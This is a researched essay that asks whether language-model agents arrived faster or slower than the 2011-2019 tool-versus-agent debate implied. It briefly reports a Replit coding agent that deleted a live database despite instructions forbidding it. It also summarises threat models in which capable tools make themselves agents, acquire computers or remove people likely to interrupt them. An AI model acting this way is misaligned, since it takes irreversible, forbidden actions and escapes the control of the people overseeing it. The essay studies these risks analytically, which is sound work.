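# Did language-model agents arrive faster or slower than the tool-versus-agent debate implied?

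## The tool-versus-agent question and what would count as agents arriving

The tool-versus-agent question is whether very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will answer questions and leave people to act on the answers, or will act themselves. The dispute among writers on AI risk goes back to a 2011 conversation between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute. The institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, then gave the dispute the terms that later writers kept.

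For ten years nobody could check much of the tool-versus-agent debate. Then language models that answered questions in ordinary English became generally available, and companies began turning them into systems that act. Part of the debate can now be checked against dated events. We can compare the speed of this change (agentization) with the pace each side gave readers reason to expect, though the answer depends heavily on what counts as an agent having arrived.

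### Route planners and self-driving cars

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change a setting to get another, or ignore it. A self-driving car may find its route in nearly the same way, but it carries out the result itself instead of leaving that to a driver. It turns the wheel, brakes for a pedestrian and takes another street when it finds the first one closed.

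Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is and what it would probably lead to, while the agent executes A. Tool AI is an AI system that reports information or plans and leaves every action to a person. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, reacting to their results. This definition of an agent is wider than Karnofsky's because it doesn't require the system to maximise anything, a difference that matters for language models.

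Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, showed with an example how catastrophe could depend on who executes A. Someone asks a superintelligent system to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would print both and a person would choose the second. Karnofsky thought tools far safer for roughly this reason, and added that a program with no goal of its own has no reason to trick the person reading its output.

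Armstrong raised the example to show where it fails. He argued that a real plan from such a system would have a great many steps, such as funding this laboratory and emailing that politician, and that people could judge it only through the system's own summary. The arrangement's safety would then depend almost entirely on whether the summary was honest and included what people care about. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent at large.

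A second worry is how soon tools would give way to agents. If people can easily convert a tool into an agent, the tool is safe only until someone does, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people would, because agents are worth more. While powerful AI remains a tool, a person still decides whether to carry out its plans. How long that period would last was therefore part of the argument about risk from early on, even where nobody gave a number.

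The two sides can be called optimists and pessimists, though the labels fit some people badly. Optimists thought that the distinction between tools and agents, or a slow passage from one to the other, lowered the risk from AI, and pessimists disagreed. Drexler (2019) fits the optimist label fairly well. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he objected that studies of superintelligence had typically pictured a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction borrowed from idealised models of human decision makers, and he proposed thinking about AI services instead. Karnofsky fits less well, because he was optimistic only about tools. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Singularity Institute were to switch on a superintelligent agent that it had designed to be friendly, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. Armstrong counts as a pessimist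 but conceded that tools had a small advantage. The labels also don't show how soon people expected agents to arrive, since someone could consistently believe that tools are safe and that everyone will abandon them within a year.

### ChatGPT as a tool, and what a scaffold adds

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text until it can continue a text plausibly, an ability that also lets it translate, summarise and answer questions. OpenAI released one with a chat interface, called ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Few people at the company expected much of the launch. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a report that some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

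OpenAI's (2022) announcement includes a sample conversation that shows what kind of system ChatGPT was. A user pastes in some code written in the programming language Go and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT asks for more context, then suggests that the program never closes a channel (a conduit between two parts of the program) and supplies a line to add. The user has to insert the line, run the program and report the result, which ChatGPT asks for at the end of its reply.

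The advice was poor. The user's code already closed the channel, and the suggested line, as OpenAI printed it, gets a capital letter wrong in the channel's name, so the program would not have compiled. A system that could run the code would have hit the error within seconds. ChatGPT could not run anything, so the user had to take every action and check every result.

Its training supports the same conclusion. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a system towards whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was based on human rankings of alternative replies, so the model learned to produce answers that people preferred and was not rewarded for completing tasks.

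ChatGPT was plainly a tool by the criterion that separates tools from agents, but it fell short of the tool Karnofsky had described in one respect. He expected a tool to list its options with a score for each, so that the user could see its reasoning. ChatGPT gave fluent answers without listing or scoring alternatives, and OpenAI warned that some answers would sound plausible but be wrong.

ChatGPT's release is a reasonable, if slightly arbitrary, date from which to measure how quickly agents arrived. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, earlier models for text and for code, were already in use, and the tool-versus-agent argument was more than ten years old. Counting from 2012 makes agents look slow to arrive almost regardless of what happened after 2022, while counting from ChatGPT makes the same events look much quicker. The later date isolates the step in dispute, from a general-purpose system that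 answers to one that acts, but it leaves out the decade spent getting to the system that answers.

Such a model becomes an agent largely through a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, feeds back results and keeps it running step after step. In the broken Go program example, the scaffold sends the model the goal, the code and a list of actions it can request, such as editing a file or running a test. The model writes a request to edit a line. The scaffold makes the edit, runs the program and adds the resulting error message to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or reaches a limit set by the programmer. At every step the model produces text, as ChatGPT did, and the scaffold carries out some of that text as commands.

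*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The guide separates these from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand and the model carries out each one. A system that always drafts a marketing text and then translates it is a workflow. It doesn't choose its actions, so it isn't an agent in the sense above, even if it is marketed as one. Willison notes that trying to define "agent" has frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s. Usage of related terms also varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and calls the loop itself the "harness". From here on, this report follows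 the looser usage, in which "scaffold" covers both.

The agent discussed in 2012 took actions to maximise a parameter. An agent built on a language model usually has a goal written in ordinary words, and its scaffold contains no quantity for it to maximise. If agents of this newer kind arrived early, that would bear on the forecasts about pace, but it would not by itself confirm what the pessimists feared about maximisers.

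### Four thresholds for arrival

In April 2023, little more than four months after ChatGPT's release, the forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked readers who had been right about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One answer credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged Gwern more correct overall because people were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could. That was a fair description of what people were attempting, but it left open how many of those attempts worked, and for whom.

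"Agents have arrived" can mean at least four things:

1. *A first working attempt.* Someone wraps a language model in a scaffold, and the result pursues a goal through several actions of its own choosing, however often it fails.
2. *A product on sale.* A company offers such an agent to paying customers.
3. *Tasks of several hours, completed at least half the time.* The hours are those that a skilled person would need, whatever time the agent takes.
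4. *Real work handed over without checking each step.* People give agents work that matters to them and look at the result, perhaps with a few checkpoints on the way.

The first threshold is easy to meet. Anthropic tells developers that many of the patterns take only a few lines of code, so once a model can follow instructions reasonably well, one person can build a working attempt in a weekend. The second threshold, a product launch, depends on a company's willingness to take risks as well as on the technology, and the launch date doesn't show how often the product succeeds.

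The third is the one researchers can measure, using the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. "Several hours" is vague, but if the best time horizon doubles at a steady rate, moving the threshold from three hours to six delays arrival by only one doubling time. The success rate needs more care. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents could *reliably* complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same agents would have a longer time horizon if they had to succeed only half the time, so figures of half an hour and several hours can both be correct. Both figures may also describe programming, which is much easier to test automatically than most work.

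The fourth threshold is the hardest to observe. It excludes what Bengio and colleagues call a human in the loop, where a person reviews and approves actions before the system executes them. People may still review the finished product, since a manager who reads a report before it goes out has still delegated the writing. Delegation alone is weak evidence that agents have arrived, because people can delegate foolishly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Replit coding assistant that was given access to real work and deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Arrival in the fourth sense should mean that people keep delegating work to an agent when they know how often it fails and what the consequences are.

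Agents could arrive faster than expected by one threshold and slower by another. Suppose a forecaster said in December 2022 that agents were ten years off because language models made too many mistakes for anyone to trust them. A working demonstration a few months later would prove her wrong at the first threshold but wouldn't refute her reason, which concerned the fourth. Another forecaster, who expected agents within the year because scaffolds are easy to write, might be right about demonstrations and products but badly wrong about several-hour tasks, which depend more on the model than on the software around it. Scoring either forecast as simply right or wrong would lose most of the information. The arguments of 2012 need even more interpretation, because they concerned AGI and superintelligence and weren't framed around any of these four events.

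### Reliability lag

There may be a delay between an agent first managing a kind of task and its doing so dependably enough for people to leave it alone. This delay is called reliability lag. The idea is older than language-model agents. A system administrator who commented under Karnofsky's post in 2012 described his habit of writing a program to answer some question and then, once it did so reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He wrote that he had learned to do this without the resulting agents making a mess of everything only through long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

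An average success rate does not show when that point has come. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions shift a little), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are), all of which they treat as independent of raw capability. They measure consistency in outcomes by running each task many times, calling the share of successes on a task *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Even an agent that succeeds nine times in ten on each task scores only 0.64. Two agents that both succeed half the time overall can get very different scores. If one always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, *p* is 1 or 0 on every task and it scores 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, *p* is always 0.5 and it scores 0. Both would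 meet a standard of 50% on that set of tasks, but a user could learn which jobs the first agent can do unsupervised, while the second would need watching on everything.

The length of the lag also depends on the job. Someone who uses an agent to draft routine emails may accept one failure in ten, particularly if the agent flags uncertain drafts, while someone who lets it make payments may not accept one in a thousand. The same agent can therefore be reliable enough for the first person and years away from being reliable enough for the second. If the first version to succeed at a task also succeeded nearly every time, there would be no lag.

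## 2011 to 2019: what the original arguments implied about pace

Hardly anyone who wrote about tools and agents between 2011 and 2019 said when agents would arrive. The writers cared about safety, and in the early exchanges about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. They mostly mentioned pace in passing, but their arguments had implications for it. The view that people will keep a powerful system in tool mode until they trust it implies a delay, while the view that a few lines of code would turn that system into an agent implies that any delay will be a choice. We can compare later events with the order each writer expected, how long they thought a capable tool would remain a tool, and what they thought would speed up or slow the change.

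### A program whose last line is "report"

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains notes from a phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed. In one email, Karnofsky wrote out the system he had in mind as a short program. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they satisfy the request. For every possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome, and remembers the action if it beats the best so far. The last line, `report($leading_action)`, reports the best action found. Under his later definitions, an agent would execute that action instead.

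Tallinn had already written that such a system was unstable, because someone could make that change just by connecting a "trivial 'master' program" to it. The master program would query the predictor for the next action, carry it out, and repeat. In his example, the loop keeps querying which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. This is close to a scaffold, except that Tallinn's version had an explicit quantity to maximise. When Tallinn asked whether adding the loop would be trivial, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." His one reservation was that a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body.

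So by May 2011 the leading optimist and the leading pessimist nearly agreed that the technical step from tool to agent was small. A capable tool would stay a tool for long only if people kept it that way, and Karnofsky thought they would. In his view, practically all software makes predictions and suggestions for a human partner, and people don't connect it to something that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". For example, he thought that connecting a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, although engineers were already working on self-driving cars.

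Tallinn expected otherwise because, if several groups had such systems, competition would push each to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure would exist but thought it was irrelevant. He argued that a tool this strong could design superweapons, so the first reckless owner would probably win whatever the others did. Even that owner would prefer to read the plans and carry them out himself, because letting the system act on its own would endanger him too. In one version of this scenario, Karnofsky gave the owner a lead of at least a week and thought that would be plenty.

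The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because an owner with a decisive lead has time to have a person read every plan. Companies selling similar products to the same customers can do this less easily, and their position is much closer to the one Tallinn described. Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about how people would be likely to use a given sort of AI, so their dispute about pace was mostly about what users and owners would do.

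Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about a more specific question, how developers would use an AGI for programming. Tallinn expected teams building one to use its early versions as an extra programmer, since software teams are always short of talent. Karnofsky was willing to bet that they would use it only in ways that were clearly safe, such as asking it for improvements and considering the answers. Both expected developers to consult the machine about its own code, but they differed over whether developers would let it make the changes. Anyone can check which prediction was right once such machines exist.

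None of the numbers in the exchange measures the delay between tool and agent. Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance to AGI within two decades, or by about 2031, and Karnofsky found the estimate reasonable. Tallinn also tried to restate Karnofsky's position as a better than 99% chance that the first AGI would be a tool like Google Maps, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Tallinn's own figure for all three together was under 10%, and probably under 1%. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes. He added that scenarios with any AGI in them made up a fairly small part of what he expected. He thought it more likely that narrower systems working with people would overtake the institute's work first, and he saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong.

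### Trust, one job at a time

By 2012 Karnofsky had turned these intuitions into a general expectation. In the part of his essay that a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". His evidence was again existing software, which can nearly always run as a tool and usually does. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring possible actions before executing any. If so, a programmer could leave out the instructions for executing actions, but another programmer could put them back. The guess therefore supports his claim that a tool is possible much better than it supports the idea that the software would remain a tool.

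He came closest to giving a timetable in a remark about collecting data. A tool that needs more data can describe what it needs and leave a person to decide. He suggested that people could give it more autonomy over time by removing particular steps of human review "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended". He called this process experimental and domain-specific. We can read this as a forecast that tools would gradually become agents, after a separate trial period for each kind of work, though he applied it only to data collection and did not say how long a trial would take.

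Karnofsky also considered people who would skip the trial to get ahead of rivals. He wrote that conventional wisdom considers it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure it will be helpful. In his view, a programmer who did so anyway would be greedy and shortsighted, and the remedy was security against such people. Here he described what sensible developers would do, but not how common he expected them to be, and the pace of agentization depends on that. If respectable companies sell agents they know are error-prone, his picture of developers is wrong, although his claim that tools are safer could still be right.

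Some readers of the repost expected a much shorter interval. One listed autopilots, trading algorithms and pacemakers, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another argued that tool AGI and agent AGI would use the same technology, and that demand for agents would not fall.

### Tools that change without anyone deciding

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that a capable tool would be free of goals. Karnofsky quotes an older essay in which Yudkowsky says that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what to learn, how to interpret what it observes and which of countless possible replies to give. If he was right, there is no safe interval between a very capable tool and an agent, because the tool already has the goals that worried him. But his claim is about how a system works internally, so it implies nothing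 about when people would let one act.

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky was mostly about whether tools were safe and whether they should have seemed the obvious solution, but one point bears on pace. He argued that Karnofsky had looked at the software people see, which is naturally the software that shows them things. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a factory robot moves, all without asking anyone. Programmers ask for human help mainly where the machine can't yet do the human's part, because advice takes time and often adds little. A reader could infer that software in each field would stay in tool mode as long as the person contributed something, but Yudkowsky did not make that forecast or name a period.

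Armstrong proposed a different mechanism in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else involved. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This could also happen less directly. A complicated plan might have the same result as a side effect, or the tool might arrange matters so that people consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

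Armstrong added, "The smarter the AI, the better this plan is." That implies a shorter interval as tools improve, which is about as close as the post comes to a statement about pace. A commenter asked whether the change would be gradual, follow some particular invention or come all at once, but there is no answer in the post. Others doubted that the mechanism would operate at all. One objected that Google Maps doesn't give a route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. One defender was sure that the argument held in a toy example but admitted that showing how far it generalised would be a much longer project.

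Two readers in the same discussion described a less exotic route, which didn't require the tool to recommend anything. One wondered how to stop people from repeatedly making a tool slightly more of an agent when each addition looked like a good idea at the time. The other thought that automating any process naturally led from question-answerer to tool to agent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom divided advanced systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a request; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Tallinn had already sent Karnofsky this classification from a draft in 2011. Bostrom also discussed tools as a further possibility. In passages quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he imagines a programmer who specifies what would count as success and leaves the software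 to search for a solution. If the software were sophisticated enough, it would also plan its own search, and might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt.

According to Bostrom, such plans appear "when the software's cognitive abilities reach a sufficiently high level". He tied the change to a level of ability and gave no year for it. A tool stays a tool until it reaches that level, after which "Agent-like behaviors may arise" without anyone intending them. He concluded that, if a tool had to be powerful enough to replace a superintelligent agent, it would be better to build an agent deliberately, since the programmers could then see its goals more easily.

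Bostrom and Armstrong both describe tools that become agents because of how well they plan. If a programmer deliberately turns a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, that is not evidence for either mechanism, however early it happens.

### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern made two arguments for why people would choose agents, and they imply different things about timing. His economic argument is that customers want the result and have little interest in the advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather be at the destination without having to drive.

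He supports this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the software improves. If a job takes five minutes of computing and five minutes of human review, dropping the review doubles the speed. If better software then cuts the computing to thirty seconds, the review takes up ten elevenths of the total, and dropping it makes the job eleven times as fast. The pressure to turn a tool into an agent should therefore increase as software improves, even if the reviewer is as useful as before.

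Gwern concluded that people would systematically prefer agents "unless they’re considerably worse". He also wrote that regulation, odd local circumstances, fear of rare disasters, or the worry that many copies of a system might fail together could slow the adoption of agents or stop it. The essay does not estimate how strong these obstacles are, so a long delay would not refute the economic argument unless agents had already become nearly as good as the people they were to replace.

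Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, is the nearest thing in these texts to a measured delay. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. During the late 1990s and early 2000s, they gradually handed over more of the game. By about 2007, in his account, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. The program took roughly ten years to go from a helpful adviser to a player that did better when left alone. This fits Karnofsky's expectation, stated on the 2011 call, that in any given field a human-computer team would surpass people before a computer did so on its own, and it also suggests that the team stage ends.

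I would not assume the ten years apply to other work, and Gwern didn't offer them as a forecast. A chess program gets a clear result from every game, and a bad move can at worst lose the game. The stage might last longer in work with slower feedback and worse accidents, but it might be shorter for a language model that improves at many kinds of work at once.

### Gwern's argument from learning

The other, more ambitious case is Gwern's claim that a system able to act would end up more intelligent than one that can only answer, because acting helps it learn. In the simplest version, points on a line are labelled "no" up to some unknown boundary and "yes" after it. A learner that receives labels for random points needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε to locate the boundary with error ε. A learner that chooses its points can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range, so the number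 it needs grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one part in a thousand, it needs about ten labels instead of a thousand. Gwern cites a result of this form for a toy problem and says that real gains vary.

Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. By his account, self-play took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could try positions that no human game contained. He also offered a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, because it can always decline to act and behave like a tool.

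That proviso allows for a delay. Gwern conceded that such systems are harder to build, can need far more computation and may use data less efficiently, but held that they still do better in the end. The argument from learning is therefore compatible with years in which the best available system is a tool, as long as agents overtake it once computing and data are plentiful. Without an estimate of when that would happen, the argument is hard to disprove early.

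Gwern also used "action" very broadly. He included how long a neural network keeps computing and its attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Attention is central to modern language models, including those that only answer questions. Progress from such internal choices may confirm that flexible computation is useful, but it does not show that a tool is becoming an agent in the sense of executing the plan itself. Only the examples in which a system acts on something outside itself, or learns from the results of doing so, count towards agentization.

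The April 2023 forum answer that sided with Gwern supports his economic argument but neither strengthens nor weakens the argument from learning. Gwern has also kept editing the essay, so its comments on GPT-3 and GPT-4 can't count as predictions made in 2016.

### Drexler's services

Drexler disagreed with Gwern about what economic competition would reward. He argued that customers value a translation or a spacecraft design, and that developers can supply each with a system built for that purpose. Bostrom had objected in 2014 that writing special-purpose software for every job would take too long, and that the jobs would change before anyone finished. Drexler replied that this work could be automated. Once AI services could develop new ones, together they could cover everything a general agent might do. He expected scientific curiosity to lead people to build AGI agents anyway, but he thought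 commercial and military competition did not by itself require them.

Drexler predicted that broad services of superintelligent quality "will (or readily could) precede" agents of that quality. The phrase "or readily could" weakens the forecast considerably, since what could happen may not. He did not say how long the gap between the two would be. He thought that AGI agents would probably come eventually "unless actively prevented", by which time people might have excellent advice and security systems to deal with them.

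Drexler wrote that "People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world", and he included stable agents with bounded tasks among the services. He did not predict that AI systems in general would be slow to act, and he expected that automating AI research could make progress surprisingly fast. He did doubt the value of a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. A coding agent that fixes a fault and stops is a service in his sense, and its early arrival is consistent with his view. Gwern counts the same system as an agent, so the two writers disagree about less than their titles suggest.

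They even use the same example, high-frequency trading, where they thought competition would push people out of the decision. Drexler called such choices tactical and contrasted them with strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, the criteria are vaguer and there is time to think. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and he expected senior people to keep the choice for themselves.

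A lot of ordinary work falls between microsecond trades and national strategy. A programmer's task for the afternoon has modest stakes and fairly clear tests of success, so it should be a candidate for delegation by Drexler's criteria. But it is less urgent than intercepting a missile, and a person has time to read the result. The criteria seem to me to favour delegating much of this work, though they give little idea of how soon that would happen.

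### Whether any optimist foresaw a reliability lag

Karnofsky came closest. If people wait until they are very confident in a system and then remove steps of review one at a time, there will be a delay between what the system can do and what they let it do. To outsiders, this would look much like reliability lag. Drexler's remarks suggest a similar delay. He noted that products built for a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release, and that handing over high-level decisions would be risky without high confidence that the system would consistently choose as people would wish.

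Neither of them argued that agents would be slow to arrive because they would keep making mistakes on work they could sometimes do. Karnofsky's imaginary program predicts at least as well as a person from the start, and the question is what people will dare to connect it to. Reliability probably got little attention because the whole debate concerned systems cleverer than their users. If a system is going to outthink everyone, its aims are a bigger worry than whether it will complete the same task twice in a row. The system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described an ordinary version of the reliability problem from his own job, but he made no prediction about AI.

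Gwern's argument implies that some buyers would hand work over before the system was dependable, which is the opposite of a lag. As machines get faster, he wrote, it may be worth replacing a person with a system that is worse in many respects but better in one that matters, such as cost or speed. His example of the consequences was Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered heavy losses when its software went wrong. He argued that such a firm can't keep many people in the loop, so nobody is in a good position to stop the failure.

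These texts therefore do not contain the argument an optimist might make that agents have been slow to arrive because they often make errors. Karnofsky could fairly claim to have expected the delay, but he would have a weaker claim to have predicted the reason for it.

### The implied forecasts

The delays below are inferences from the arguments, because none of the writers gave a delay in months or years. Gwern has two rows because one of his arguments could fail without the other.

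| Author | Implied order | Implied delay between capable tool and agent | Observation that would count against the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Human-computer teams, then a tool AGI, then agents as people come to trust them | However long people need to become very confident of safety | Mainstream developers let capable systems act while knowing that they are unsafe or error-prone |
| Tallinn | A tool might come first, but a self-improving system is more likely | Only until someone connects a simple loop | Competing groups hold capable tools for years without connecting one, or connect many and find that none works |
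| Yudkowsky | None stated; a very capable tool would already have goals | None stated | A very capable question-answerer turns out to have nothing like goals guiding its thinking |
| Armstrong | Tool, then agent, through the tool's own plans | Shorter as tools get smarter | Tools become much more capable, and their plans still don't tend to give them more autonomy |
| Bostrom | Tool, then unplanned agent-like behaviour | Until the software's internal planning is powerful enough | Extremely powerful planning software shows no such behaviour |
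| Gwern, economic argument | Tool, then agent wherever the agent is not considerably worse | Shrinks as software improves, unless law or fear of disaster intervenes | Buyers keep people in the loop where agents do about as well for less money and nothing forbids their use |
| Gwern, argument from learning | Agents overtake tools in intelligence | Until computing and data make up for harder training | With ample computing and data, systems that never learn by acting remain the most capable |
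| Drexler | Broad services, including agents with bounded tasks, then AGI agents | None stated; people keep strategic decisions throughout | Open-ended AGI agents arrive before broad services, or leaders routinely hand strategy to AI |

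## 2020 to 2023: how both sides restated their case for language models

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. Neither side of the tool-versus-agent debate had described such a system. GPT-3 showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own, yet it could write what someone pursuing a goal would do next, such as a tenant trying to get her deposit back. Over the next three years, writers on both sides revised their arguments to account for language models. Some of the new arguments concern how soon people would build agents, and others concern what those agents would be like. Whether agents arrived early or late is evidence for or against only the first kind.

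### A predictor and the characters it plays

Given the words "The cat sat on the", a model like GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower this penalty across an enormous amount of text. To write a passage, a program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next word.

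A language model continuing a story in which a thief plans to rob a museum and a detective plans to stop her needs sensible plans for both to do it well. The model has neither character's goal, and it can equally well write an ending in which both fail. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. The model is to a character roughly as the laws of physics are to a person taking an exam, so a character's wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the ability to give the right one.

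GPT-3 fit the optimists' picture poorly. The tool Karnofsky described works out the best action for a stated purpose and reports it, whereas GPT-3 continues a question with plausible text, which may be a common mistake or another question. The same model, unaltered, also writes an agent's next move if the prompt calls for one, so "tool" describes a way of using it more than a kind of system.

Language models posed a different problem for the pessimists, because Yudkowsky had argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, yet a model could draw up plans for almost any character without apparently having goals of its own. Janus explained this by arguing that training does not reward a predictor for steering events. During training, nobody feeds the model's own writing back to it or scores what that writing leads to, so it can't lower its penalty by making later text easier to predict.

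Janus was mainly making a claim about what language-model agents would be like, but two of the points bear on pace. First, better prediction need not produce better agents, since an excellent predictor of a chess beginner's moves will play like a beginner. Second, janus suggested in passing that people usually left GPT waiting for questions partly because it lost coherence over long stretches and made things up, which discouraged them from letting it run by itself. This is closer than anything in the earlier debate to a forecast that unreliability would delay agents, though janus did not say for how long.

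The best reply to janus's essay is an earlier point by a forum writer called Veedrac, which janus cites. Veedrac pointed out that a model's actions can amount to those of an agent that kills you even if the model doesn't care about consequences. If a character writes a command to delete files and a scaffold runs it, the files are deleted whether or not anything wanted that. Janus's argument also applies most clearly to models trained only by prediction. The essay left open how far reinforcement learning from human feedback would change them, and ChatGPT, released about three months later, had been trained that way.

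### Leaking agency and added agency

Gwern thought language models had strengthened his 2016 case that tools would become agents. In a forum comment in late 2021, he wrote that his rebuttal of Karnofsky still basically stood. He cited military drones as evidence, because promises that a human would always authorise their use of force had not lasted ten years. He also saw GPT-3 as a sign that agency is the default in any interesting system, a claim his economic argument had not needed. In his view, agency appears without anyone engineering it in, and it is hard to keep out, much as security holes are hard to keep out of software.

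A reader challenged this in 2023, writing that language models showed a surprising lack of agency for their apparent intelligence and that no alignment theorist had predicted the gap. Gwern answered that they showed an enormous amount of agency. He argued that they had learned from text written by agents, produced plans without being asked, and could usefully control a robot without further training. By his account, someone had connected GPT-3 to a command line and tried to make it autonomous within a few weeks in June 2020, and companies devoted to building agents followed soon after.

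Unprompted plans are some evidence that a predictor can become agentic without anyone intending it. The command line, the robots and the start-ups show people adding agency on purpose, as his economic argument predicts. They also bear on pace, because they imply a delay of weeks between a capable model and a first attempt, though they don't show how many of the attempts worked. The reader replied that a model will use the tools it is given and then go silent, with no discernible drive to change the world. That is a good objection to the idea that agency emerges by accident, but it doesn't apply when a company supplies the drive itself.

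Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepted that people would build agents but disputed where their intelligence would come from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compared a language model to a forklift. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and the strength belongs to the person and the forklift together. Similarly, a person or an AI agent could use a model's intelligence to pursue their own goals, and many agents could use the same model.

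In the comments, Barak estimated that roughly 99.9% of the computation behind a model such as GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and the rest into the "adapter" that made it a chatbot. He argued that nobody could train a system through trillions of adjustments if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. This contradicts Gwern's argument from learning, according to which systems that act should end up more intelligent than systems that only answer. It doesn't contradict the economic argument. If anything, it implies that developers could quickly turn models into agents, because an agent needs only a small addition to a model that somebody has already trained.

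One commenter replied that tools could be more intelligent than agents "temporarily". Another conceded that training on prediction mostly yields intelligence without agency. This commenter added that the result is very easy to turn into an agent, as Auto-GPT (an early scaffold for OpenAI's models) had just shown, and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak had already granted most of this. He and the commenters still disagreed about whether it matters that the intelligence comes from a part with no goals. Barak thought this made a world of many competing agents more likely than one with a single dominant agent, but he did not claim that a world of many agents would be safer.

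### How strong the pressure was, and where it stopped

Even if buyers prefer agents, they may not want very much agency. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made this point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which listed gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence and appeared three months before ChatGPT's release. She began with the utility maximiser, a system that always takes whatever action best serves a single measure of value. No physical system can do this fully, because the calculation is intractable. She called anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising a pseudo-agent, including people.

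Grace was interested in the weak ones. She imagined a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It does not look for new ways to tidy, and none of its reflexes would lead it to make itself more consistent. Buyers of something closer to a maximiser would gain by naming an aim and leaving the strategy to the machine, but they would lose if it pursued a slightly wrong aim too thoroughly. Grace expected the market to settle well short of the extreme, and noted that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

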